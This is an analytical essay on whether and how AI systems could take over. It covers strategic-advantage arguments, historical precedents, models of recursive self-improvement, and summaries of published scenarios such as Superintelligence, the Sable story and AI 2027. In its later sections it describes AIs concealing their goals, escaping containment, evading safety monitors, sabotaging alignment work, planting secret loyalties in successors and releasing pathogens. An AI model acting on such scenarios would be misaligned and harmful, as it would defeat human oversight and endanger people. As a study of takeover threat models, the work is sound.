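Large numbers of copies also make a plan harder to keep secret. If each of 317 million copies had an independent 1 in 100 million chance of revealing it, the chance that none did would be only about 4 percent. One revelation might not stop the plan, since people might not believe it or agree on what to do. Karnofsky shows that warnings could fail, but he doesn't show that this is likely.

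Karnofsky argues that we could not count on other AIs to defend us if they all had different goals from humans and were willing to join forces. A balance of power between companies or countries would then offer little protection, because the total strength of AIs compared with humans would matter more than who owned them.

Capable AIs could help people resist by looking for attacks, designing defences and running equipment, but this objection assumes that some of them would stay under human control, which is disputed. Its strength depends on what share of AIs would remain reliable, and the calculation of how many copies could run doesn't estimate that share.

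### One leader or many rivals

An AI with capable rivals might still win if it was far enough ahead of them. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough that its holder could dominate all rivals. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that an AI that became strongly superintelligent even a few months before any other might have such a lead. It could then stop the others from catching up and become a "singleton", a single decision-maker with no serious opponents.

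The advantage from a lead of a few months depends on how fast AI progresses. If an AI's capability, on some suitable measure, doubles every year, a project that is six months ahead of an otherwise identical one is about 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the project 64 times as capable. Bostrom's argument therefore depends heavily on rapid growth, which might come from AIs improving themselves.

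Davidson and colleagues give several reasons one project might pull ahead. Rising costs could force competitors out, and a government could merge several projects into one. The first project to automate AI research could start improving much faster than the others. It could then use its lead to buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or sabotage them. It could also keep its best systems to itself. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them.

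There are also reasons to expect several strong AIs. Competitors can copy published ideas, hire each other's staff and learn from each other's products. A company that wants to make money has to sell access to its models, and a government that fears falling behind can fund its own project. Davidson and colleagues note that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had topped the leaderboard of one difficult science test by April 2025. They cite this as evidence that AI development is concentrated, but it also shows that no single company had kept the lead.

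The lead an AI would need also depends on how strong its opponents are. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in an online reference guide, points out that a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to do so today. Similarly, an AI that could overwhelm today's defences might fail against people with better ones, including defences that earlier AIs helped build.

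People could lose control even if many AIs were competing with one another. The AIs might fight and harm people in the process, or agree to divide the world among themselves. One of Karnofsky's readers raised the more hopeful possibility that fierce early competition would give people time to react before any AI became dominant.

### The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

History offers cases in which small groups defeated much larger ones. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, uses three from the early sixteenth century:

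- **Hernán Cortés** landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he and his allies captured the Aztec capital.
- **Francisco Pizarro** arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage and used him to control the empire.
- **Afonso de Albuquerque** usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, sometimes from opponents with more cannons.

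Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with only modest advantages in technology and cunning can sometimes conquer a large region quickly, even when the force knows little about the region and its own members are fighting each other. If that is right, an AI might not need godlike technology to take over.

All three conquerors relied on local allies. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, about 1,000 Spaniards fought alongside 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors. The Spanish later broke their treaties and took control of their allies too. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might similarly begin as a conflict between human factions, one of which has AI advisers that end up in charge.

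Disease is a major complication. In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett argued that smallpox and other European diseases did more to destroy the American empires than technology or strategy did. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir, and their deaths led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had more immunity to these diseases, until the late nineteenth century.

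Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso, and that Cortés had captured the Aztec emperor and found important allies before smallpox arrived. Even if disease reduced an empire's strength by 90 percent, an empire that had been 10,000 times as strong as the invaders would still be 1,000 times as strong. Barnett thought that losing so many people would weaken an empire far more than that, because the chain of command would collapse. If the empire lost 99.9 percent of its strength, it would be only 10 times as strong as the invaders, and their victory would be much less surprising.

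Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, first responded to such criticism by limiting the conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then removed the limit after reading three long histories. In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said the reading had not changed the overall view.

The political scientist Jason Sharman is more sceptical of European military superiority. His *Myths of military revolution* argues that European expeditions overseas lacked the tactics and institutions said to have made European armies superior. His later book, *Empires of the Weak*, compares the conquests with Europe's less impressive record elsewhere. According to StrategyPage's summary, Europeans built large land empires only in the Americas, where disease mattered more than military superiority, and mostly held small coastal settlements in Africa and Asia. The New York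 Journal of Books' review adds that Europeans often deferred to powerful local rulers, many of whom cared little about controlling the sea.

Afonso is a weaker precedent for conquering the world because seizing ports, though a remarkable achievement, did not give him control of the empires behind them. Even in Peru, Spanish dominance was not complete until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

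Like the conquistadors, an AI could exploit divisions among its opponents and turn some of them into allies. It could also increase its numbers much faster than the conquistadors, whose reinforcements had to come by ship from Spain. But the Aztecs and Incas knew almost nothing about the invaders, while developers can study an AI before releasing it, and they own the computers it runs on. The conquistadors also brought diseases to which they were largely immune, and an AI would not necessarily have a similar advantage.

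### Coups by small forces

Coups are a more recent example of small groups taking power. Davidson and colleagues report more than 200 successful ones between 1950 and 2010, some of which needed only a few battalions because the rest of the army did not intervene. Plotters often succeed by making victory look inevitable, so that potential opponents decide not to resist.

An AI might win as coup plotters do, by dividing or confusing its opponents rather than defeating them all in battle. But a successful coup usually takes over a state whose soldiers and officials keep doing their jobs and whose taxpayers keep paying. People who would accept rule by a general might not accept rule by an AI. A coup also happens in one country, while an AI seeking lasting control of humanity would have to deal with every government that could threaten it.

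Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with people using AI to seize power, which would be a human takeover. They identify three dangers:

- **Loyalty to one leader:** governments or armies could replace people with AI systems that obey a single person.
- **Secret loyalty:** an AI could appear to serve an institution while working for someone else.
- **Exclusive access:** a few people could control AI systems with much greater abilities than anyone else's.

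Even dictators currently need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this limit on their power, especially if armies widely deployed autonomous weapons. A leader might control such weapons through a badly designed chain of command, while someone outside it might hack them or build secret loyalties into them. A group with exclusive access to advanced AI might build its own force in secret. To reduce these risks, Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers, that independent auditors check it for hidden loyalties, and that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup.

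The same developments could make an AI takeover easier. If AIs controlled the weapons and did the government's work, a misaligned system might no longer need human supporters either. Davidson and colleagues also warn that AI systems that only appeared loyal might help someone stage a coup and later seize power for themselves.

These scenarios assume much more capable AI and, in most cases, armies that have given it a lot of control. History shows that a small force can take over a state when others stand aside, but not that it could do so without any human support.

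### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. This four-year lead did not give the United States control of the world, and the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe during the same period.

In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed nuclear technology under an international agency. According to a comment on Grace's reading guide, the Soviet Union, which did not yet have a bomb, rejected the plan because it expected to be outvoted in the agency. The United States had a large technological lead but did not secure agreement even on how to control the technology.

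Like an advanced AI project, the American nuclear programme gave the United States a powerful technology that its rivals wanted to copy. But an AI might also be able to design its own successors, negotiate with allies and govern a defeated country, which a bomb cannot do, so its lead could be broader and could grow faster. However, people controlled the bomb, while an AI attempting a takeover would first have to escape its owners' control.

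The lesson for AI depends on why the American nuclear monopoly did not lead to world domination. One explanation is that American leaders and voters did not want to fight another enormous war to rule the world. An AI with an open-ended goal and little concern for people might not hold back in the same way. Another explanation is that the lead was never decisive. The United States had only a few bombs at first, and the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its army and territory in the Second World War. If that was the main reason, an AI would need much more than one overwhelming weapon to defeat a large and determined country.

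## Mathematical models of recursive self-improvement

The value of a lead depends on how quickly AI improves, and AI might improve much faster once it did the research itself. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that machines would leave human intelligence far behind. Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for this loop, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones.

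Good's conclusion also requires that the difficulty of making improvements grow no faster than the machines' ability to make them. Suppose each machine works twice as fast as the one that designed it, and the first design takes a year. If every design requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, and even an endless series of designs would fit within four years. If every design requires three times as much work, the second takes 18 months, the third takes 27, and progress keeps slowing down. Good's explicit assumptions could be true in both cases. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism and adds that the loop could also stall for lack of some essential input.

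### The standard equation

Most recent models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how it applies to AI:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

- **A** is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of compute. dA/dt is how fast A is rising.
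- **L** is the amount of research labour.
- **δ** sets how productive each researcher is.
- **λ** is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41 percent.
- **β** is greater than 0 and allows for ideas becoming harder to find. If β is 0.5, doubling A raises dA/dt by only 41 percent, so A's percentage growth rate falls by 29 percent.

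With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in A is slower than exponential. But AIs that can do research as well as people provide labour of their own. If they do all the research on a fixed amount of compute, C, then L = CA, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. Substituting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β) = kA^r

Here k = δC^λ and r = 1 + λ − β. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising and A becomes infinite in finite time. Since r exceeds 1 only when λ exceeds β, Good's missing premise in this model is that λ exceeds β.

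To see how much this matters, let A start at 1 and let k be 1 per year. After t years, A is (1 + t/2)² if r = 0.5, e^t if r = 1, and 1/(1 − t/2)² if r = 1.5:

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

If r is above 1, a project that stays a fixed time ahead of a rival has a growing lead in software efficiency. Suppose r is 1.5 and the rival follows the same path five weeks (0.1 years) behind. The leader's software is about 1.2 times as efficient as the rival's after one year, and four times as efficient after 1.9 years. If r were 1, the ratio would stay at about 1.1.

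An r slightly above 1 has much less effect at first than it does later. When r is above 1, A becomes infinite after 1/((r − 1)k) years, which is ten years if r is 1.1 and k is 1. After 1.9 years, A would be 8.2, compared with 6.7 if r were 1. Two years of rough data might not be enough to tell whether r was 1 or 1.1.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson define r differently, as λ/β, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). This ratio, the returns to research, is roughly how many times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, r is 2 by their definition but 1.3 in the equation above. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, because r equals 1 in each when λ equals β.

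Ord points out that the standard equation describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. In Karnofsky's calculation, a hundredfold rise in efficiency would turn 317 million copies of an AI into about 32 billion without making any of them smarter. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, because AIs could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Growth that accelerates without becoming infinite

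Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects an AI's abilities to become infinite. An equation that predicts infinite ability can still be accurate for a while, just as exponential growth describes a population well until food runs short. But Ord argues that the standard equation, in which ability A grows at the rate kA^r, makes infinity seem too easy to reach, because any faster-than-exponential growth it describes becomes infinite in a finite time.

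Other equations give growth between these two extremes. For example, each AI researcher might contribute in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another. Then dA/dt = A log A. If A starts at 2 and t is in years, A reaches about 7 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. A grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at all times.

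Ord's main argument concerns the time from one improvement to the next, which he calls the generation time. The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next one. But researchers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help them. If each generation takes a fixed amount of time, only a finite number can occur before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total improvement by that date is also finite.

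For example, suppose that each generation takes six months and adds A² to A. If A starts at 1, it grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then, after two and a half years, about 3.3 million. In the corresponding continuous equation, A becomes infinite after six months.

Growth can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Ord cites a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI researchers took two years to double the speed of computers, the faster computers would let them make the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on, with speed becoming infinite after four years.

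Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Better software for directing a model might take seconds to write, but better training takes months and new chipmaking equipment can take decades. If no doubling in Solomonoff's example could take less than a month, computers would be 64 times as fast after four years instead of infinitely fast. Their speed would then increase 4,096-fold each year, which is still too fast for people to keep up with.

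Ord describes a plausible course for an intelligence explosion. Growth starts out exponential, at the pace of human research. It accelerates as AI shortens the generation time, then becomes exponential again at a much faster pace once that time stops falling. Finally, it levels off. The training data, the type of chip or the basic design of the models might stop growth well short of any ultimate limit on intelligence. For a takeover argument, the level AIs reach matters as much as how fast they reach it, because they could run out of software improvements while still being worse than people at dealing with governments.

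A measure of AI progress can also go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. If a system stops making mistakes on some kind of task, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but it may still be unable to do anything else. Ord warns that this applies to a popular measure, the length of the tasks that a model can complete.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether AI progress has already reached self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if human researchers, compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. They use "intelligence explosion" only for growth to infinity in finite time.

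Their basic model separates the efficiency of AI software from the capabilities of the resulting AI. Greater efficiency affects future research in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it makes AI more capable, which helps with the research. Efficiency accelerates if:

s + pq > 1

Here s is the percentage change in the pace of improvement, dA/dt, when efficiency rises by 1 percent and capabilities stay the same. The parameter p is the percentage change in dA/dt when capabilities rise by 1 percent, and q is the percentage rise in capabilities when efficiency rises by 1 percent. If s is 0.5, p is 0.2 and q is 2, then s + pq is 0.9 and growth slows down. If p is 0.3 instead, s + pq is 1.1 and growth accelerates. In the standard equation, s is 1 − β and pq is λ, so s + pq is r.

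To apply the condition to real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it and measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that merges many AI benchmarks into one score. They use three quantities:

1. **The returns to research.** Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
2. **The effect of efficiency on the score.** Past models suggest that it takes about 15 percent more efficiency to gain one point.
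3. **The effect of the score on research.** This is how much more research gets done when AI gains one point, and they have almost no direct evidence for it.

If returns to research are 1, a 15 percent gain in efficiency takes about 15 percent more research effort. Progress is therefore self-sustaining only if each such gain makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent. In February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive, and over roughly the same period the score of its models rose by 16 points. Spreading a fourfold gain evenly over 16 points gives:

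ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9 percent per point

To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4 percent. Faster engineers do not speed up research by the same amount, because research also needs other things, such as compute for experiments.

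This suggests that AI progress was not self-sustaining on average over the period, but the threshold is uncertain too. Estimates of how much software efficiency improves each year range from about 2.5-fold to tenfold. If everything else stays the same, replacing the threefold figure with 2.5-fold gives a threshold of about 18 percent, and replacing it with tenfold gives about 7 percent. The 9 percent gain exceeds the lower threshold. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI coding tools grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026.

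The average gain per point may also understate the current gain. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain to be increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also derives a threshold of 1, in this case for a "reproduction number" like the one used for epidemics. The number compares how much each improvement helps later research with how quickly further progress becomes harder. If it is above 1, a small extra improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. More money and researchers can speed up progress without changing this number, so fast progress does not prove that AI is driving its own improvement. Slow progress does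 not rule it out either.

Measuring one company may also give the wrong answer about whether self-improvement will accelerate. Suppose an improvement at either of two AI companies leads to 0.7 times as much further improvement at the same company and 0.4 times as much at the other, which copies or buys the results. Each company alone is below the threshold of 1, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, so improvement accelerates. Any one company would find this harder to stop than acceleration that depended only on its own work.

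### Narrow improvement and growth spurts

An AI could become much better at AI research without becoming much better at other things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. Recursive self-improvement requires only narrow capabilities. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate first, because a computer can quickly check whether a change made a program faster. It is much harder to check whether a business strategy or a diplomatic message was good.

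This is a problem for the argument that an AI good at AI research could soon acquire every other skill. Of Bostrom's six superpowers, hacking offers quick feedback of this kind, but strategy and social manipulation usually do not. Still, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it with almost everything.

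AI research itself may progress unevenly. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a million times as efficient would not quite double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". It would end once the other process used nearly all of the compute, and would resume only if AI learned to improve that process too.

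### Diminishing returns

Thorstad, who also criticised the power-seeking theorems, argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that claims of an intelligence explosion rest on implausible assumptions about growth. One of his main reasons is that good ideas tend to become harder to find. For example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

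Diminishing returns alone do not prevent an explosion, however. The standard equation already includes them as β, and growth still accelerates if λ is larger than β. During the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, chip density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled just over four times, or nearly five doublings of density for each doubling of researchers. If AI software showed similar returns, and each doubling of its efficiency doubled research labour, those returns would be far above the threshold for accelerating growth. But chipmakers also spent more and more on factories and equipment, so researchers alone did not produce those gains.

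The dispute is therefore about how quickly returns diminish. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares estimates of λ/β for software, including those from Eth and Davidson, Ege Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), and Ho and Whitfill in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

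| Source | Type of software | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

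Most of the central estimates are above 1, which counts against the view that diminishing returns make an explosion implausible. But four of the six ranges extend below 1, and all the estimates are based on a past period when people did most of the research and compute was growing quickly.

Tadepalli also argues that passing this threshold would not be enough. In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides AI research into many tasks, each of which limits how much the others can contribute.

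In this model, AI can improve by becoming able to do a larger share of the tasks, or by doing more work with the same compute on the tasks it can already do. Acceleration sustains itself only if both happen fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay the rest, whereas an AI that only becomes able to do more tasks has to spread the same compute over all of them.

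Efficiency and capability improvements each have their own returns to research, and both returns must exceed 1. Tadepalli's main estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations to allow for uncertainty, drawing the inputs from ranges based on published evidence. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the evidence, most of which is old and imprecise.

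The simulations are more useful for identifying the main sources of uncertainty. In 80 percent of them, the returns were lower for efficiency than for capability. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else combined. AI companies have much of the data needed to measure this rate but publish little of it.

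### Shortages of compute

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, and having more researchers does not create more of it. If the two are good substitutes, a company with plenty of AI labour can manage with fewer experiments. If they are complements, labour without compute achieves little. Economists often represent these possibilities with a formula that has one extra parameter, ρ:

R = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

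R is total research input, C is compute for experiments and L is labour, and all three equal 1 at the start. When ρ is negative, compute and labour are complements. If C stays at 1 while L grows without limit, R approaches 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32 when ρ = −0.2. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar limit for this value of ρ, with software progress only about 30 times as fast even with an unlimited supply of godlike AIs.

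The limit is very sensitive to ρ. It is about 1,000 if ρ is −0.1, but 4 if ρ is −0.5 and 2 if ρ is −1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate ρ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the formula and got conflicting results. One suggests that labour can readily substitute for compute, and the other that research needs the two in nearly fixed proportions.

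Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive. The question is hard to settle partly because nobody knows whether useful experiments must get larger as the largest models do. If ideas that work on a small model usually work on a large one, researchers can test many ideas cheaply. Otherwise, they need experiments close to full size, which few companies can afford.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that allowing for compute bottlenecks cuts the returns to research about threefold, to less than 1. In their calculation, compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input and labour for the rest. With compute fixed, doubling labour raises research input by only 26 percent (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). They propose experiments to test such assumptions, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets.

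Better algorithms may also be of little use unless training compute increases too. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that progress in AI algorithms had mostly helped large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which an AI's capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A measures the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect.

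One good reply to this evidence is that companies may have developed algorithms for large training runs because they expected to have more compute every year. University researchers with little compute already look for algorithms that work well on a smaller scale. If compute stopped growing, companies or their AIs would have a reason to do the same, though nobody knows how much progress they would make.

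Progress could still accelerate greatly for a time despite a bottleneck. If research input can rise 32-fold and no further, AI could advance by many years' worth of human research before progress eventually slows as ideas become harder to find. Ord notes that even a steady tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of progress into each year, without an explosion in the mathematical sense. The argument for a takeover depends on AI getting far enough ahead of its opponents, which a temporary acceleration might achieve.

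### What the equations leave out

None of the equations above represents opponents, factories or governments. The standard equation holds compute fixed, but some models let it grow. Davidson and Houlden point to earlier work that includes research on better chips and rising spending on compute. In an extended version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, more capable AI raises economic output, which pays for more compute and data. But that version leaves out the steps of finding a site, connecting it to the power grid and waiting for machines to arrive.

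Burtsev's model includes several research organisations and physical limits on the scale of AI deployment. The organisations share improvements with one another, and none tries to sabotage a rival or shut down a dangerous AI.

Cunningham and colleagues discuss politics separately from their equations. They report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and think political and social barriers could stop a technically possible acceleration. A government might also order a company to stop, or help it go faster.

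The models also assume that the AI can keep doing research and that nobody cuts off its compute. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could let a single misaligned AI corrupt all its successors, but his equations do not cover whether the AI's developer would notice.

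## Published takeover scenarios, step by step

A takeover scenario has to specify what opponents, factories and governments do, which most of the equations leave out. Five accounts published between 2014 and 2026 follow AI systems from a misaligned goal towards control of the world. In two, a single AI hides its intentions and gathers strength until it can strike. In the other three, people hand over much of the control themselves.

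### An AI that hides until it can strike

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a four-phase takeover scenario. The scenario begins with a "seed AI", an early system that can improve its own design but still depends on its programmers.

1. **Pre-criticality:** human researchers do most of the work of improving the AI.
2. **Recursive self-improvement:** the AI becomes better at AI research than they are, and improves itself until it has all six superpowers.
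3. **Covert preparation:** it makes a long-term plan and pretends to be cooperative. If its developers have isolated it, it persuades someone to let it out or hacks its way out. It then gets money and compute by legal or illegal means.
4. **Overt implementation:** it is strong enough to stop hiding. It might attack people directly, or simply build over the land and resources they need to live.

The programmers see a helpful system and have no reason to act. By the fourth phase, Bostrom assumes that nobody can stop it. The scenario depends almost entirely on the second phase. An AI that came out of it as a brilliant researcher but a poor strategist might fail in the third. A reader of Grace's *Superintelligence 8* suggested another order, in which an AI with extraordinary social skills persuades human researchers to improve it. That AI would need less technical ability at first, but it would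 deal with many more people who might realise what it was doing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a much more detailed story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is summarised in a SuperSummary study guide of the same title. A fictional company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which has a long-term memory, performs better the more machines it runs on, and reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. Galvanic gives it 200,000 chips for 16 hours to work on mathematical problems. Overnight, Sable's reasoning changes so much that Galvanic's safety measures no longer detect thoughts of escape. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that was still unsolved when the book came out, but holds back to avoid attention. It also influences its own later training so that future copies will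 follow its plan.

Galvanic then supplies copies of Sable to large companies. The copies begin to coordinate, steal Sable's weights and gain access to 2,000 chips through crimes such as theft, fraud or blackmail. Over the next few months they earn money, find human helpers and sabotage rival AI projects, but they cannot reach some military laboratories, so Sable causes a pandemic with an engineered virus. People come to depend on its copies for treatment. A tenth of the world's population dies within six months, resistance to automation disappears, and robots gradually replace the dead. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself without changing its goals. It becomes superintelligent and uses the planet's matter and energy for its own projects, and humanity dies out.

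Bostrom's AI becomes superintelligent before it seeks power in the world. Yudkowsky and Soares's AI, Sable, has to gain most of its power before it becomes superintelligent, so they must explain how an AI with limited abilities gets money, helpers and robots. They often suggest several ways it could do this. Sable also keeps enough people alive to run and maintain its infrastructure until robots can do it.

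Human opposition plays a much smaller part, because nobody organises against Sable. The engineers are pleased with its results, the authorities arrest a researcher for the outbreak, and the world fights the disease rather than the AI behind it.

Several of Sable's abilities went beyond those of existing models. AI in Context, which made a video version of the scenario, lists them in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the video, Sable runs as many separate copies and reasons in text, and AI in Context argues that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a similar disaster. The change removes some speculative assumptions, but Galvanic's staff would have a better chance of spotting an escape plan if Sable had to write it out.

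### Control lost through delegation

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, writes in *What failure looks like* (2019) that failure will probably look different from the familiar picture of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise.

In his account, companies, police forces and governments give work to many automated systems rather than a single AI. These systems start with whatever access their jobs require. Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly, such as profit or the number of reported crimes. A system could lower reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. People correct such failures until the systems become too complicated for them, and then they automate the corrections too. A country that stops using AI falls behind economically and militarily. Human control fades with no clear end point,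 so this part of the account describes gradual disempowerment rather than takeover.

In the second part, some systems seek influence. Such a system would have reason to perform well in training, so training would reward it along with systems that simply do their jobs. Christiano does not know how common influence-seeking systems would be, but finds it very plausible that they would appear by default. At first they would make themselves useful and look harmless. Small failures might alert people, but if people handled those well, they might never get a medium-sized warning.

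Then, during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, many systems fail together and people cannot recover. A takeover could also be bloodless. Military leaders might issue an order, find that their automated forces don't follow it, and discover that whatever they use to respond doesn't follow orders either.

Christiano explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) why people could not take control back. Once people have delegated work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way to get it done, and the AIs are powerful enough to stop them from trying.

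Christiano's scenario explains well how AI systems could gain resources and become hard to shut down, because organisations already find it hard to abandon technology they depend on. He says much less about what the systems do after human control collapses. The collapse might also cut off their electricity and repairs, and systems with different goals would have to share control or fight over it.

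Christiano assumes in his account that AI spreads through the economy before people lose control. If progress were very fast, he would expect essentially the same problems to arise inside an AI company instead.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American firm, OpenBrain, that is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent, in September 2027. Its newest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any person. OpenBrain trained Agent-4 by rewarding success at difficult tasks, and often could not tell honest answers from ones that only looked honest. As a result, Agent-4 aims to succeed and treats OpenBrain's rules as obstacles.

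OpenBrain trusts Agent-4 a great deal from the start and has it handle the company's cybersecurity. Agent-4 runs as 300,000 copies at 60 times human speed, while only about ten people at OpenBrain work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Agent-4 plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself, and sees no reason to escape.

Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, and a whistleblower tells the press. The US government sets up a committee with OpenBrain to oversee the company. Because DeepCent is so close behind, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Events then move quickly:

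- **Late 2027:** Agent-5 hides evidence of its disloyalty and becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials.
- **2028:** American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Governments let AIs direct new industrial zones, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year.
- **2029:** The two countries make peace and replace their AIs with a shared successor, Consensus-1. The old AIs helped to design it, and it secretly serves their interests.
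- **2030:** Consensus-1 decides that people are in the way of its expansion and kills almost everyone with biological weapons and drones.

Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in detail why people give the AI resources and fail to shut it down. The decision to continue is close, and the alternative "slowdown" ending begins with a 6–4 vote the other way. Both endings share the same history up to the vote, so the AI's abilities alone do not determine the outcome. Even in December 2027, people could probably still switch Agent-5 off if they tried.

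After that, the story depends heavily on Agent-5's political skill. A few sceptics warn about Agent-5, but others ignore them because earlier predictions of disaster did not come true. Kokotajlo and colleagues give a believable account of how one government might come to trust an AI, but less reason to think that every powerful institution in the world would give in.

AI 2027 acknowledges other possibilities in its notes. OpenBrain might never have caught Agent-4, and a misaligned AI might try to escape, for example if it doubted that it could control its successor.

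### Whether defenders would have the same technology

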